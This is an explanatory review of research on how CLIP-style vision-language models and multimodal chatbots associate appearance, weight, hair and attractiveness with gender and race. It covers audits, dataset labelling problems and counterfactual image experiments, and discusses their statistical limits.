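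Newer models do better on this measure. The 15 SigLIP 2 models averaged 86.4 per cent, while the models trained on OpenAI's original data averaged 70.6 per cent and varied widely. Guessing would give about 50 per cent. The best of the 194 models reached 89.2 per cent, but still got more than one face in ten wrong in its worst group.

Larger models tended to score higher, but this seems to be because they also had better training. In 26 comparisons where only model size changed, the larger model did worse on its worst group 16 times, and the average change was a loss of about half a percentage point. The amount of training data predicted accuracy more reliably. Filtering the data gave mixed results on hair. Models trained on one filtered collection of about a billion pictures averaged 81.1 per cent, against 52.7 per cent for an unfiltered collection of the same size. At around two billion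 pictures, models trained on filtered and unfiltered collections scored almost the same, at 78.0 and 77.7 per cent.

Sarridis and colleagues measure whether a model recognises blond hair when it has to choose, not whether it would return a hair label at all. A model could score perfectly on their test and still rank "blonde" above "senator" only for women. They also report only the worst group's accuracy, so the gap between blond men and blond women is unknown. Still, a model that fails to recognise blond hair on men will return "blonde" too rarely for them, which is one way a gap like the one in the congressional test could arise.

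### How the So-B-IT audit works

The broadest audit of these models for judgements and inferred categories is So-B-IT (Social Bias Implications Taxonomy), presented in *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models* (Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). It uses a list of 374 words, sorted into types of bias such as occupation, religion, crime and appearance. The researchers took some of the words from earlier research and others from GPT-3.5, keeping about 40 per cent of the model's suggestions.

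The appearance list has 25 words. Several concern body size: "chubby", "fat", "overweight", "thin" and "underweight". "Obese" is on the separate health list. Other appearance words are judgements of looks, such as "beautiful", "ugly", "sexy" and "unattractive". None of the 25 appearance words describes hair colour or texture, and the closest is "groomed".

The audit turns each word into a caption, such as "a photo of a chubby person", and computes the cosine similarity between the caption and every face in the training part of FairFace. FairFace has 108,501 photographs from Flickr in total, with roughly equal numbers of women and men and of people from seven racial groups.

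First, they take the 100 faces closest to the caption and count how many belong to each group. Since the groups are about the same size, an unbiased model should return a fairly even mixture. Normalised entropy sums up how even it is:

*H* = −(Σᵢ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ) / log *K*

Here *K* is the number of groups and *p*ᵢ is group *i*'s share of the 100 faces. *H* is 1 for an even mixture and 0 if all the faces come from one group. If 90 of the faces are men and 10 are women, *H* = −(0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1) / log₂ 2 ≈ 0.47. Mild imbalance lowers entropy only slightly, to 0.97 for a 60/40 split. Entropy is also the same whichever group is larger, so 90 women and 10 men would give 0.47 too.

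The second measure, the association score, uses all the faces and does show direction. For a caption *c* and a group *G*, it is:

score(*c*, *G*) = (mean similarity of *c* to faces in *G* − mean similarity of *c* to all other faces) / standard deviation of the similarities over all faces

The score is an effect size, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. For example, if a caption's average similarity is 0.24 for one group and 0.23 for everyone else, with a standard deviation of 0.02, the score is (0.24 − 0.23) / 0.02 = 0.5.

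The two measures can give very different impressions of the same model. Suppose there are equal numbers of women and men, their similarities to a caption follow bell curves of the same width, and women have a score of 0.5. The curves overlap a great deal, but the top 100 faces, about one in a thousand, are far out in the tail, and roughly 85 of them would be women. A search engine that shows only its first page of results would therefore look far more biased than one would expect from the averages.

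### What the audit found about body size and looks

Hamidieh and colleagues applied the audit to four versions of CLIP. They give detailed results for OpenCLIP, a version trained on about two billion public web pictures with captions. For each group, they list the word with the highest association score in each category. The last column of the table below converts the scores into the chance that a random face from the group matches the word better than a random face from outside it. The conversion again assumes that the scores follow bell curves of equal width.

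| Ascribed group | Top appearance word | Score | Chance of a better match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | handsome | 1.19 | 85% |
| Women | pretty | 0.68 | 70% |
| East Asian | cute | 0.58 | 66% |
| White | unattractive | 0.31 | 59% |
| Middle Eastern | handsome | 0.26 | 57% |
| Latino | overweight | 0.19 | 55% |
| Black | young | 0.19 | 55% |

The two scores for gender are large, but they are weak evidence of whom the model treats as good-looking. English speakers mostly call men "handsome" and women "pretty", so a model that has learned English will match the words to faces the same way. Scores for "beautiful" or "attractive", which people use for both men and women, would be more informative, but the main results don't include them.

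The result for Latino faces bears most directly on weight stigma. "Overweight" was their top appearance word and "obese" their top health word, both with a score of 0.19. Because these related words came from separate lists, the result is less likely to be an accident of wording, and the large number of photographs makes chance unlikely too. But a score of 0.19 is small. A randomly drawn Latino face would match "overweight" better than a randomly drawn face from another group only about 55 times in 100. In a search for "a photo of an overweight person", about 24 of the top 100 faces would be Latino, compared with 14 in an even mixture.

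The table also gives only the highest-scoring of 25 words for each group, so Latino faces did not necessarily score higher than other groups for "overweight", even though it was their top word. White faces could have scored 0.25 for "overweight" without changing the table, because their top word, "unattractive", scored 0.31. "Chubby" is on the word list, but the paper gives no score for it for any group.

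Some groups may also match nearly every caption less well than others. The highest-scoring political word for Black faces was "populist", at −0.07, so Black faces matched every political word on the list less well than other faces did. Hamidieh and colleagues found few Black or Latino faces among the 100 best-matching faces for most words about behaviour. They worry that a system built on such a model would fail to describe these people at all. A low score may therefore reflect how the model handles a group's photographs in general, rather than the meaning of the particular word.

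The association of "unattractive" with white faces would be unexpected if the model reproduced a simple racial ranking of beauty. One possible reason is that CLIP handles negation badly and may treat "unattractive" as close to "attractive". Comparing the scores for both words would help to settle this.

Crowd workers assigned each person's race and gender from the photograph, so "Latino" here means that workers judged the person to be Latino, and they may have relied on some of the same stereotypes as the model. Hamidieh and colleagues argue that because each picture shows only a face, any link to a word must come from the model's bias. That is reasonable for "terrorist" but too strong for "overweight", because a full face is some evidence of a heavy body. The people in one group's photographs may have had fuller faces than those in another's. Nobody recorded their weights, so the audit can't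 separate a stereotype from a difference in the sample.

In the audit, gender imbalance, measured by normalised entropy, was greatest for occupations, and racial imbalance was greatest for religion, politics and education. Both were smaller for appearance. Hamidieh and colleagues also searched the captions of a related training dataset for the sources of the occupational stereotypes, but did not do the same for words about looks.

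### Removing gender bias from CLIP

One of the four models, DebiasCLIP, is a version of CLIP that other researchers had altered to reduce gender bias. They added a few embeddings to the start of every text query and trained them so that a second network could no longer predict a person's gender from the match scores. DebiasCLIP had the least gender bias of the four models but the most racial bias.

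In OpenAI's original CLIP, East Asian faces matched "ambitious" and "rich" better than white faces did. DebiasCLIP linked these words considerably more strongly to white people than CLIP had, and less strongly to Southeast Asian people. The gap between women and men narrowed mainly among white people. For "terrorist", the gap between Middle Eastern men and women widened.

Hamidieh and colleagues compare this to whack-a-mole, in which hitting one mole makes another pop up. The training penalised the model only for revealing gender, so nothing stopped it from relying more on race. However, DebiasCLIP uses a different image network from the original CLIP model in the audit, which may explain some of the difference in results. A before-and-after test on the same network would be stronger evidence. Even so, the results are a good reason to check race and body size after any attempt to remove gender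 bias.

### How closely CLIP agrees with human raters

So-B-IT compares groups with one another, but it doesn't test whether a model's use of "overweight" or "attractive" matches people's judgments. Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI*, using 1,004 computer-generated faces from earlier psychology research. At least 30 crowd workers had rated each face on 34 scales, such as thin to heavy.

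The researchers gave 43 CLIP models a pair of opposite captions for most of the scales. For weight, they computed each face's similarity to "a photo of someone who is overweight" and subtracted its similarity to "a photo of someone who is skinny". For looks, they used "attractive" and "ugly". They then ranked the faces by the result and compared the ranking with the human one, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. These are the average correlations for models trained on three amounts of data:

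| Scale | 80 million pictures | 400 million | 2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Hair colour | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Long hair | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Cute | 0.41 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Attractive | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Well-groomed | 0.11 | −0.04 | 0.12 |

The models' rankings of the faces by weight matched people's rankings about as closely as their rankings by hair colour did, even though only hair colour is plainly visible in a portrait. The faces are not those of real people, so they have no true weight. The agreement shows that CLIP has learned people's shared impression of what a heavy person's face looks like. It is not evidence that the impression is accurate, which an application would need in order to label real people "overweight".

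The models' agreement with the raters was only moderate for attractiveness and close to zero for grooming. The best predictor of a model's agreement with the raters on any scale was how much the raters agreed with one another. Across the 34 scales, the two were correlated at 0.72 to 0.76, depending on the model family. More training data also increased agreement, but larger networks made no detectable difference. Wolfe and colleagues conclude that the more widely an impression is shared in the society that produced CLIP's training data, the more strongly CLIP learns it.

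Their raters, however, were mostly white Americans. A model's attractiveness scores may match these raters' judgments but not those of people elsewhere, and the study's data can't show how large the difference is. The study also doesn't compare the models' errors for different racial groups, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the So-B-IT result for Latino faces.

### Clothing, emotion and sexual descriptions

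An earlier study examined whether CLIP treats women mainly as bodies, which psychologists call objectification. *Contrastive Language-Vision AI Models Pretrained on Web-Scraped Multimodal Data Exhibit Sexual Objectification* (Wolfe, Yang and colleagues, 2023) used photographs made for objectification research. They show ten white women from the waist up with neutral, angry, sad and happy expressions. Each woman poses once in a black shirt and once in a black bra for every expression and hairstyle, so the person and the intended emotion stay the same while the clothing changes.

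The researchers had nine CLIP models compare the photographs with phrases such as "angry person" and with the same phrases without the emotion ("person"). For each photograph, they subtracted the average similarity to the plain phrases from the average similarity to the emotional ones. They divided the difference between the clothed and partly clothed averages by the standard deviation, as in the So-B-IT score. A positive result means the model links emotion more strongly with the clothed women.

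For strongly angry faces, the effect was significant in seven of the nine models. In six, it was above 0.8, which is conventionally considered large. For strongly sad faces, it was significant in five. Results for happy faces showed no consistent pattern. ViT-L/14, one of the most widely used CLIP models and the one OpenAI's researchers had used for the congressional test, showed no significant effect for anger or sadness. For strong happiness, its effect was large and in the opposite direction.

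The effect also appeared in written descriptions. The researchers used a captioning program that relies on CLIP to generate 1,000 captions for each photograph. Words for the woman's emotion appeared less than half as often when she wore a bra. For angry women in bras, words for anger appeared less than once in 1,000 captions. Maps of the parts of each picture that most affected the match highlighted only the face in the clothed photographs, and the face and chest in the others.

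One explanation is that the model has learned to treat undressed women as objects. Another is that a bra is unusual in a portrait and takes up space in a short caption, just as objects in a garage displaced labels such as "pretty" in the audits of taggers. Photographs of shirtless men with the same expressions would help distinguish between these explanations, but Wolfe and colleagues point out that no matching set of men exists. The sample also can't show whether the effect differs by race, because all ten women are white.

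In another experiment, which included men, the researchers collected pictures of female and male scientists, doctors and chief executives from Google's image search, 20 of each, and left out any that were sexually suggestive. They compared the pictures with sexual phrases, such as "person to undress", and with names of occupations. Relative to the pictures of men, the pictures of women were significantly closer to the sexual phrases than to the occupations in eight of nine models for business, seven for medicine and three for science. The largest effect was 1.20.

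This result is relative because the test subtracts one similarity from another. A model could therefore get a positive score by linking "executive" strongly with men, without linking women to sex at all. The congressional test found such a link between men and "executive". The weaker results for science suggest that the occupation words account for part of the effect, because a general tendency to sexualise women should appear in all three fields. Separate scores for the sexual phrases would show how much of the effect comes from linking women to sex.

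### Attractiveness in scores for generated faces

Recent work uses these models to measure and improve image generators, so their tendency to favour certain faces has a practical effect. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) used CLIP's embeddings to check whether faces generated without any mention of looks lean towards those generated as attractive. Female faces from Stable Diffusion 3.5 did, by 0.021 for white women, 0.006 for Black women and 0.003 for Asian women. Male faces showed no significant lean. The differences are tiny but statistically very clear. CLIP agrees only moderately with people about attractiveness, so some of the pattern may come from CLIP rather than the generator.

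Developers also use reward models, which score generated pictures by how much people are likely to prefer them. Several well-known ones are versions of CLIP retrained on people's choices between pairs of pictures. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) edited photographs of faces to strengthen one attribute at a time and recorded how the scores changed. The reward models favoured attractive faces regardless of the caption.

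ImageReward showed less of the bias than the other models. This may be because the people whose choices it was trained on received instructions that put the least weight on personal taste. Training a generator to raise these models' scores could produce better-looking people in every picture, even for prompts with no reference to looks.

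## Training images, captions and annotators as sources of the labels

A model that links a word such as "hair" or "overweight" with one group of people learned the link from its training data. Photographers may show the group differently, caption writers may mention different things about it, or a dataset's makers may give annotators categories that suit some groups better than others. Google and OpenAI have not released the training data for their systems, so researchers have looked for these causes in large public datasets.

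### How photographs show women, men and heavier people

In *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets* (2023), Meister, Zhao and colleagues looked for differences between pictures of women and men in COCO and OpenImages, two collections widely used to train and test vision models. They trained a neural network to distinguish pictures of women from pictures of men, then hid parts of each picture to find out which parts it relied on. They scored the network by the chance that it would rank a random picture of a woman as more "female" than a random picture of a man, so guessing would score 50 per cent.

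The network scored 93.4 per cent on COCO with the whole picture visible, and 70.8 per cent when a rectangle covered the person and left only the background. Skateboards and ties were associated with men, and hair driers and handbags with women. A simpler model given only each picture's average amounts of red, green and blue scored 58.0 per cent, probably because many pictures of men show grassy sports fields and many pictures of women are close-ups.

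The close-ups matter most for appearance labels. In COCO's training pictures, women fill an average of 18 per cent of the image and men 13 per cent. The network also associated women with standing still and men with action, such as jumping or playing a sport. A caption writer has little to describe in a close, still portrait except hair and face, but can mention what a distant skateboarder is doing. A model could therefore learn to describe women's hair more often even if caption writers treated women and men alike.

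Meister and colleagues did not test that last step, and they make no causal claims. Framing also cannot directly explain the labels on the congressional portraits, because those portraits frame everyone in much the same way. But a tagger could apply an association learned from less uniform pictures to those portraits.

News photographs often show heavier people in stigmatising ways. Medical Xpress' *News sites continue to stigmatize people's weight, study suggests* (2023) describes a University of Connecticut study of 445 stories about obesity on eight American and British news sites. The researchers classed an image as stigmatising if it had any of five features, such as an undue focus on the person's abdomen, a lack of clothing, or a stereotyped activity like eating fast food. They found such images 70 per cent of the time when the stories focused on heavier people. The American sites showed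 54 per cent of heavier people in this way, a lower share than in studies from a decade earlier. Women appeared in the images significantly more often than men.

The researchers found the stories by searching for "overweight", "obesity" and "obese". Training data taken from pages like these would pair those words with photographs of bare stomachs and fast food, and more often with photographs of women. The study did not test a model or show how many such photographs any training set contains.

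### What people mention when they describe a picture

Flickr30K is a collection of photographs, each with several descriptions written by crowd workers. The workers were told to write one simple sentence of under 100 characters, without unfounded assumptions, but were not told which of a person's features to include. To find out which features they chose, van Miltenburg, Elliott and Vossen (2018), in *Talking about other people*, started with 19,634 different phrases for people. They kept those that ended in a word such as "woman" or "boy", cleaned them up, and sorted the remaining 3,401 by hand into 20 categories.

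Several of the categories concern appearance: attractiveness ("pretty", "ugly"), weight ("skinny", "obese"), build, height, and the colour, length and style of hair. Some workers judged beauty or weight without being asked to, and a captioning model trained on their sentences can learn to do the same. Van Miltenburg and colleagues think automatic descriptions of people's weight would probably do more harm than good.

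Their work records the range of phrases workers used, but not how often they used each one or for whom. It does not show whether workers mentioned looks, hair or weight more for women than for men, or more for one racial group than another. To find out, researchers would need to count the words separately for each group, ideally on pictures with similar framing.

The framing of a picture affects how people describe it, since a picture that shows only a face leaves little else to describe. Van Miltenburg and colleagues compare Flickr30K with Face2Text, a collection of descriptions of faces. In an annotated part of Face2Text, 85 per cent of the descriptions mention physical traits, and some give details such as the shape of the jaw.

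Hamidieh and colleagues searched LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned images from the open web, for captions that contained both an occupation and a gendered pronoun. Of the 18,742 such captions with "nurse", 69.0 per cent had a female pronoun, as did 72.1 per cent of those with "maid". Of those with "CEO", 74.2 per cent had a male pronoun.

These proportions match the direction of the occupational stereotypes in the So-B-IT audit. The search covered only occupations, so it supports a similar explanation for appearance labels only by analogy. Even for occupations the evidence is indirect, because the OpenCLIP model in the audit was trained on a different, larger LAION collection. In addition, most nurses are women, so the count for "nurse" could reflect either a stereotype or the actual workforce.

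### The categories offered to CelebA's annotators

CelebA, the celebrity collection used in the blond-hair test above, has 202,599 pictures of about 10,000 people. Each picture is labelled yes or no for 40 attributes, including "Attractive", "Chubby" and "Double Chin". Its makers' paper says only that a professional labelling company supplied the labels. *Server, server in the cloud. Who is the fairest in the crowd?* (2017) reports, based on emails with one of the makers, that 50 paid women and men aged 20 to 30, recruited in mainland China, did the work within three months. "Attractive" therefore records the taste of a small group of young adults in one country, who were judging mostly Western celebrities.

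The same paper estimates that each person made about 50 decisions a minute, but its other figures imply roughly four, unless several people judged each picture. Labelling 202,599 pictures for 40 attributes takes about 8.1 million decisions, or 162,000 per person over 90 eight-hour days.

A dataset's list of attributes limits which labels a classifier trained on it can return. CelebA has "Chubby" but no "Slim". It has "Straight Hair" and "Wavy Hair" but nothing for tight curls, braids or locks, which the CROWN Acts protect. It also has no option for "can't tell".

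The table below combines two analyses. *Fair Attribute Classification through Latent Space De-biasing* (2020) gives the share of training pictures with each attribute and how those pictures divide by ascribed gender, but omits "Double Chin". For *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* (2022), Wu, Bezold and colleagues had two new annotators independently judge the same 1,000 pictures. They also found 5,068 pairs of CelebA pictures that show the same photograph of a face, and checked whether each pair's original labels conflicted.

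| Attribute | Pictures with it | Larger group among them | Disagreements in 1,000 pictures | Inconsistency across duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attractive | 51.4% | women, 77% | 377 | 0.19 |
| Chubby | 5.8% | men, 88% | 110 | 0.24 |
| Double Chin | not given | not given | 58 | 0.22 |
| Brown Hair | 20.3% | women, 69% | 284 | 0.23 |
| Blond Hair | 14.9% | women, 94% | 101 | 0.08 |
| Gray Hair | 4.2% | men, 86% | 37 | 0.10 |
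| Eyeglasses | 6.5% | men, 80% | 3 | 0.02 |

The last column corrects for how common each attribute is. If a share *p* of the duplicate pictures has an attribute, random labelling would produce a conflict in a share 2*p*(1 − *p*) of the pairs, so:

inconsistency = conflicting pairs / (2*p*(1 − *p*) × all pairs)

A value of 0 means no conflicts, and 1 means as many as random labelling would produce. "Chubby" applied to about 7 per cent of the duplicates, so random labelling would produce about 662 conflicts. There were 159, which gives a value of 159/662 ≈ 0.24.

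By this measure, "Chubby" is slightly less consistent than "Attractive", although it sounds more factual. The new annotators disagreed on "Chubby" 110 times, about as often as two people would if each ticked 5.8 per cent of the pictures at random. They may have ticked a larger share, in which case they did better than chance. "Brown Hair" is only slightly more consistent than "Chubby", presumably because brown shades into blond and black. Even for "Blond Hair", the annotators disagreed on one picture in ten, so some of the errors that Sarridis and colleagues counted in their blond-hair test may come from the labels rather than the models.

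Somewhat more than half of CelebA's pictures show women. A woman's picture is about two and a half times as likely as a man's to be labelled "Attractive", while a man's is nine or ten times as likely as a woman's to be labelled "Chubby". The difference in "Chubby" may arise because film and television employ more heavy men than heavy women. The annotators may also have used different standards for men and women. *Fair Attribute Classification* concluded from inspecting examples that the standards for "Attractive" and "Young" depended on the person's gender, but the standard for "Chubby" did not. Some of the men labelled young looked older than some of the women labelled not young.

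In CelebA, the label for heaviness is applied mostly to men, while the news photographs in obesity stories show more women. A tagger could therefore learn to associate heaviness with men or with women, depending on which kind of picture dominated its training.

Women receive more "Attractive" labels than men but are held to a stricter standard. *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA* (Park and He, 2026) grouped attributes that tend to occur together and assigned each picture to the group that fitted it best. In the group that combined youth, makeup, jewellery and smiling, 74.7 per cent of women and 28.4 per cent of men had the label "Attractive". In the group that combined grey hair, baldness, facial hair, neckties, "Chubby" and "Double Chin", the figures were 5.9 per cent for women and 9.9 per cent for men. This was the only group in which a larger share of men than women had the label.

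Few women belong to that last group, and they may differ from the men in it in other ways. The pattern remained when Park and He rebuilt the groups without using gender, but only 255 of the 21,030 pictures in the corresponding group showed women. They also trained separate models for each gender to predict "Attractive" from the other attributes. "Chubby" lowered the prediction for women but had little effect, or a slightly positive one, for men. A classifier that accurately reproduces CelebA's labels can therefore also reproduce this double standard.

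### Testing whether the data cause the labels

Inspecting a dataset can reveal a skew that matches a model's output. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) is the largest comparison of this kind. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues trained software to label the perceived gender and race of nearly 200 million people in its pictures. They did not rely on pronouns because captions often reveal little about who is in a picture. They then measured how often women and men appear with particular categories of words. A linear formula based on these counts predicted 60 to 70 per cent of the gender bias in CLIP and Stable Diffusion models trained on the data.

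That is a close match, but it doesn't prove that the counted words caused the bias. Suppose captions mention hair more often in images of women, and women also appear in more close-ups. A model might label women's hair more often because of the captions, the close-ups or both. Counting caption words would show the same skew in each case, but rewriting the captions would help only if they were part of the cause. To find out whether they were, researchers have to change the data and retrain the model.

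*Fair Attribute Classification* describes an experiment with three training sets made from CelebA, equal in size but with different gender balances among the pictures labelled "High Cheekbones". The researchers trained a classifier on each set and compared how often it missed the trait in women and in men.

| Larger gender's share of "High Cheekbones" pictures | Gap in miss rates, percentage points | Overall precision score |
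|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7.0 | 95.1 |
| 70% | 19.6 | 94.8 |
| 90% | 31.3 | 94.1 |

The researchers changed only the balance, so this is good evidence that an uneven balance widens the gap. The overall score barely moved, so a developer who checked only that score would miss the wider gap. A gap of 7 points remained with equal numbers, so balance was not the only cause. Adding 160,000 pairs of artificial faces, designed to separate the trait from gender, hardly changed the gaps.

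"High Cheekbones" is an unreliable label. Wu and colleagues' two annotators disagreed on it in 512 of 1,000 pictures, about as often as if each had tossed a coin. In CelebA the label often occurs with "Smiling", so the classifier may have learned to detect smiles. The experiment still shows that the gender balance of a label affects who receives it, whatever the label means.

In a similar experiment on contrastive models, *CLIP the Bias* (2024) trained CLIP models on balanced and unbalanced data, then measured how much each favoured the word "man" over "woman" for 8,000 general photographs. Balancing the data reduced the preference, but adding more data did not. The data used last had a strong effect, even when they made up only a tenth of the training. A short final round of training on balanced data could therefore be an effective remedy. Counts over a whole dataset may also predict a model's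 bias poorly if the last data used in training differed from the rest.

Neither experiment changed how often "attractive", "overweight" or words for hair appeared with each group. Researchers could test the effect of words for hair directly by training two otherwise identical models, one on ordinary captions and one on captions that mention women's and men's hair equally often, and comparing the labels the models give the same portraits.

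## Experiments on how multimodal chatbots describe people's bodies, hair and looks

Researchers can test whether a person's body or hair affects what a finished chatbot writes by changing the picture. They don't have to retrain the model, as they would to test whether training data cause a label. They prepare counterfactual images, which differ in one trait of the person and as little else as possible, then ask the chatbot the same question about each and compare the answers. For example, two pictures might show a doctor in the same room, coat and pose, but thin in one and heavy in the other. If the chatbot describes the thin doctor as "competent" and the heavy one as "lazy", the doctor's body is the likely cause. A chatbot's wording is partly random, so a single pair proves little, and researchers repeat the comparison over many pictures.

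### Making pictures that differ in one trait

Howard, Fraser and colleagues (2024) used generated pictures in *Uncovering Bias in Large Vision-Language Models at Scale with Counterfactuals* because photographs of two real doctors differ in far more than weight. Their collection, SocialCounterfactuals, has about 171,000 pictures of people at work, such as plumbers, surgeons and pastry chefs. The image generator Stable Diffusion made them with a technique that keeps a picture's layout while the words describing the person change, so each set shows one scene with different people in it.

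| Traits that vary | Number of sets | Pictures per set |
|---|---|---|
| Race and gender | 7,936 | 12 |
| Physical trait and gender | 5,052 | 10 |
| Physical trait and race | 836 | 30 |

The physical trait is skinny, obese, young, old or tattooed, so a set that varies physical trait and gender has five women and five men in the same job. The list doesn't include "average build", so the experiment can compare obese people only with skinny, young, old and tattooed people.

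The method's main weakness is that the image generator can change more than the intended trait. Stable Diffusion learned what "obese" looks like from pictures on the web, where news photographs, for example, often show heavier people in stigmatising ways. It might give the heavy office worker a tighter shirt or a duller expression as well as a larger body. In this experiment, some chatbots used "sweaty" and "untidy" disproportionately often for obese people, but the word counts can't show whether the pictures contained those details or the chatbots made them up. Howard and colleagues acknowledge that the pictures may themselves be biased.

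Some critics argue that you can't change only a person's race or gender, because these affect the person's whole life. Howard and colleagues reply that they are changing a picture, which has no life history. That is a fair answer, but it works only if the generator leaves everything else in the picture unchanged.

*Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026) uses versions of the same real photograph in which only the face differs. This avoids a wholly generated scene, but it can't test the effect of body size because the body stays the same.

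### What the models wrote about heavier people

Howard and colleagues tested five downloadable models: LLaVA-1.5 in two sizes, BakLLaVA, InstructBLIP and LLaVA-Gemma. They also tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on a sample of 26,000 pictures. Each model answered every question three times per picture, and the downloadable models together produced more than 57 million answers.

The five main prompts were requests for a detailed description of the picture, a backstory, a self-description written as if the model were the person, five keywords for the person's characteristics, and five keywords for their personality traits. None of the prompts mentioned weight, race or gender.

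To measure offensiveness, the researchers used Perspective, an automatic service that scores text from 0 to 1 by how likely it is to be toxic. For each set of pictures, they calculated:

MaxToxicity = highest toxicity score in the set − lowest toxicity score in the set

A value near 0 means the model was about equally polite, or equally rude, to everyone in the scene. The averages were mostly low, so the researchers also reported the 90th percentile, the value that the worst tenth of sets exceeded. These are the 90th percentiles for the question about characteristics:

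| Model | Sets varying race and gender | Sets varying physical trait and gender |
|---|---|---|
| BakLLaVA | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| LLaVA-1.5, larger | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| LLaVA-1.5, smaller | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| LLaVA-Gemma | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o | 0.13 | 0.18 |

The gaps are larger in the second column for every model. Set size can't explain this, because larger sets are more likely to contain an extreme score, and the sets in the second column have fewer pictures. Among the answers above the 90th percentile in these sets, 60 to 80 per cent concerned obese people. Two of the ten people in each set are obese, so an even split would give 20 per cent.

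Toxicity scores are a crude measure of prejudice against heavy people. Perspective may give a high score to any answer containing "fat", even one that only describes the picture. Three of the researchers checked a sample of 50 answers and agreed closely with Perspective about which were offensive, but people may also consider "fat" offensive in a list of five keywords.

The choice of words is more informative. For every word, the researchers compared how often it appeared in answers about one group and in answers about all the others:

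score = log₂(word's share of the text about the group / word's share of the text about other groups)

The researchers kept words with a score of at least 1, meaning they were at least twice as common for the group, and had GPT-4 pick out those that might express a stereotype. For obese Latino people, the larger LLaVA model's list included "chubby", "sedentary" and "diabetes". BakLLaVA's included "lazy", "ugly" and "unprofessional", and InstructBLIP's included "incompetent" and "unemployed", even though all the pictures showed people in jobs. Two of the models described skinny women as princesses or goddesses.

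GPT-4o used fewer openly insulting words, although its list for obese men included "hunched", "shy" and "misunderstood". These lists don't show how common the words were overall, because a word could qualify with only ten uses, or three for GPT-4o, if it was rarer for other groups. The lists are also incomplete, since GPT-4 identified only 29 per cent of the words that human annotators considered stereotypical.

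The researchers also counted words related to competence in the answers about characteristics. The downloadable models used the fewest such words for obese and old people. This may be partly because other words displaced them, as when a tagger returned "toolbox" instead of "pretty" for people in a garage. If two of the five keywords are "overweight" and "heavyset", only three remain for words like "skilled" or "intelligent".

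Howard and colleagues also asked the downloadable models to rate each person from 1 to 10 on their first impression as a job candidate, job performance, warmth and competence. All five models tended to give obese people lower ratings, while the differences for most other groups were small or inconsistent. Because each answer is a single number, neither displacement nor the word "fat" can explain the lower ratings. The questions about warmth and competence encouraged the models to judge by looks, because they included a claim that a new study had shown this was possible. The question about job performance contained no such claim, and obese people still received lower ratings on it.

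However, three of the models suggested relatively high salaries for obese people in the sets that also varied race. A negative answer about someone therefore doesn't reliably predict a model's other answers about them. The ratings also depend on how the image generator depicted obese people. Howard and colleagues repeated their toxicity test on 4,934 real photographs and found broadly similar trends for race, but those photographs had no labels for body size.

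Part of the bias comes from the language model rather than the picture. The researchers gave each chatbot's underlying language model a written description, such as "an obese doctor", in place of the picture. Across comparable tests, the toxicity gaps of the chatbots and their language models were correlated at 0.50 to 0.77. Still, in the sets varying physical trait and gender, four of the five chatbots had larger gaps at the 90th percentile than their language models did. This may be because a picture can make models more willing to commit to a judgement, even when nothing in it is relevant to the question. Results on the social bias questions in *CSR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for the safety and reliability of models that take both pictures and text, suggest such an effect.

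Some models did much better when Howard and colleagues added an instruction to the question about characteristics, telling the models not to judge by body type or other physical traits. The larger LLaVA model's 90th percentile fell from 0.39 to 0.18, but LLaVA-Gemma's rose from 0.30 to 0.38. The researchers suggest that smaller models may be less able to follow several instructions at once.

### Making the same face more attractive

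Attractiveness is harder to vary than weight because people disagree about it. In *Beauty and the Bias*, Gulati, D'Incà and colleagues (2025) applied a beauty filter from a popular selfie app to photographs of 462 real people. The people wore identical clothes and had neutral expressions, and the backgrounds were plain. At least 25 people had rated each photograph in earlier research. The filter raised the average attractiveness rating of 96.1 per cent of the faces and lowered none.

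The researchers showed the 924 pictures, one at a time, to seven downloadable models with between 4 and 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. They asked 91 questions that required the models to choose between two answers, such as whether the person was confident or insecure, or a doctor or a nurse. Because the order of the options can influence the choice, the researchers used four versions of each question and ran each version three times.

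For each question, they then tested whether the filtered and unfiltered faces received significantly different answers. The table gives the average share of questions with a significant difference.

| Type of question | Questions | Share affected by the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Good or bad traits, such as trustworthy or untrustworthy | 33 | 92.6% |
| Jobs for which looks matter, such as model or makeup artist | 8 | 91.1% |
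| Geography, including immigration | 4 | 89.3% |
| Wealth | 5 | 85.7% |
| Jobs stereotyped by race | 12 | 79.8% |
| Jobs stereotyped by gender | 19 | 73.7% |
| Other traits | 8 | 71.4% |
| Education and religion | 2 | 64.3% |
| All questions | 91 | 83.8% |

The paper's abstract gives slightly higher figures than the table, 86.2 per cent for all questions and 94.8 per cent for good or bad traits, but the seven models' results average to the figures in the table.

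For traits that are good or bad, the filtered faces received the better answer in 210 of the 214 significant results. This resembles the attractiveness halo that psychologists have found in people. A neutral portrait gave the models no basis for judging whether someone was trustworthy, and the person was the same before and after the filter.

The percentages are easy to misread. They give the share of questions on which the filter had a detectable effect, not the share of people whose answers changed. The test that the researchers used, the Kruskal–Wallis test, ranks all 924 pictures by how often they received a given answer, then compares the ranks of the two groups. Its statistic, *H*, is related to the share of the variation in ranks that the filter explains:

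share explained = *H* / (number of pictures − 1)

With two groups, a result is significant at the researchers' threshold if *H* is above about 6.63. The filter therefore needed to explain only about 0.7 per cent of the variation (6.63/923) for a result to be significant. Many of the effects may have been much larger, but this can't be determined from the 92.6 per cent figure.

Gulati and colleagues also chose some of the questions because they expected looks to affect the answers. They took the words from the So-B-IT list closest in meaning to terms such as "beautiful" and "ugly", and added each word's opposite. The results for those questions can't be generalised to everything a user might ask. The models also couldn't answer that they didn't know, which is often the right answer.

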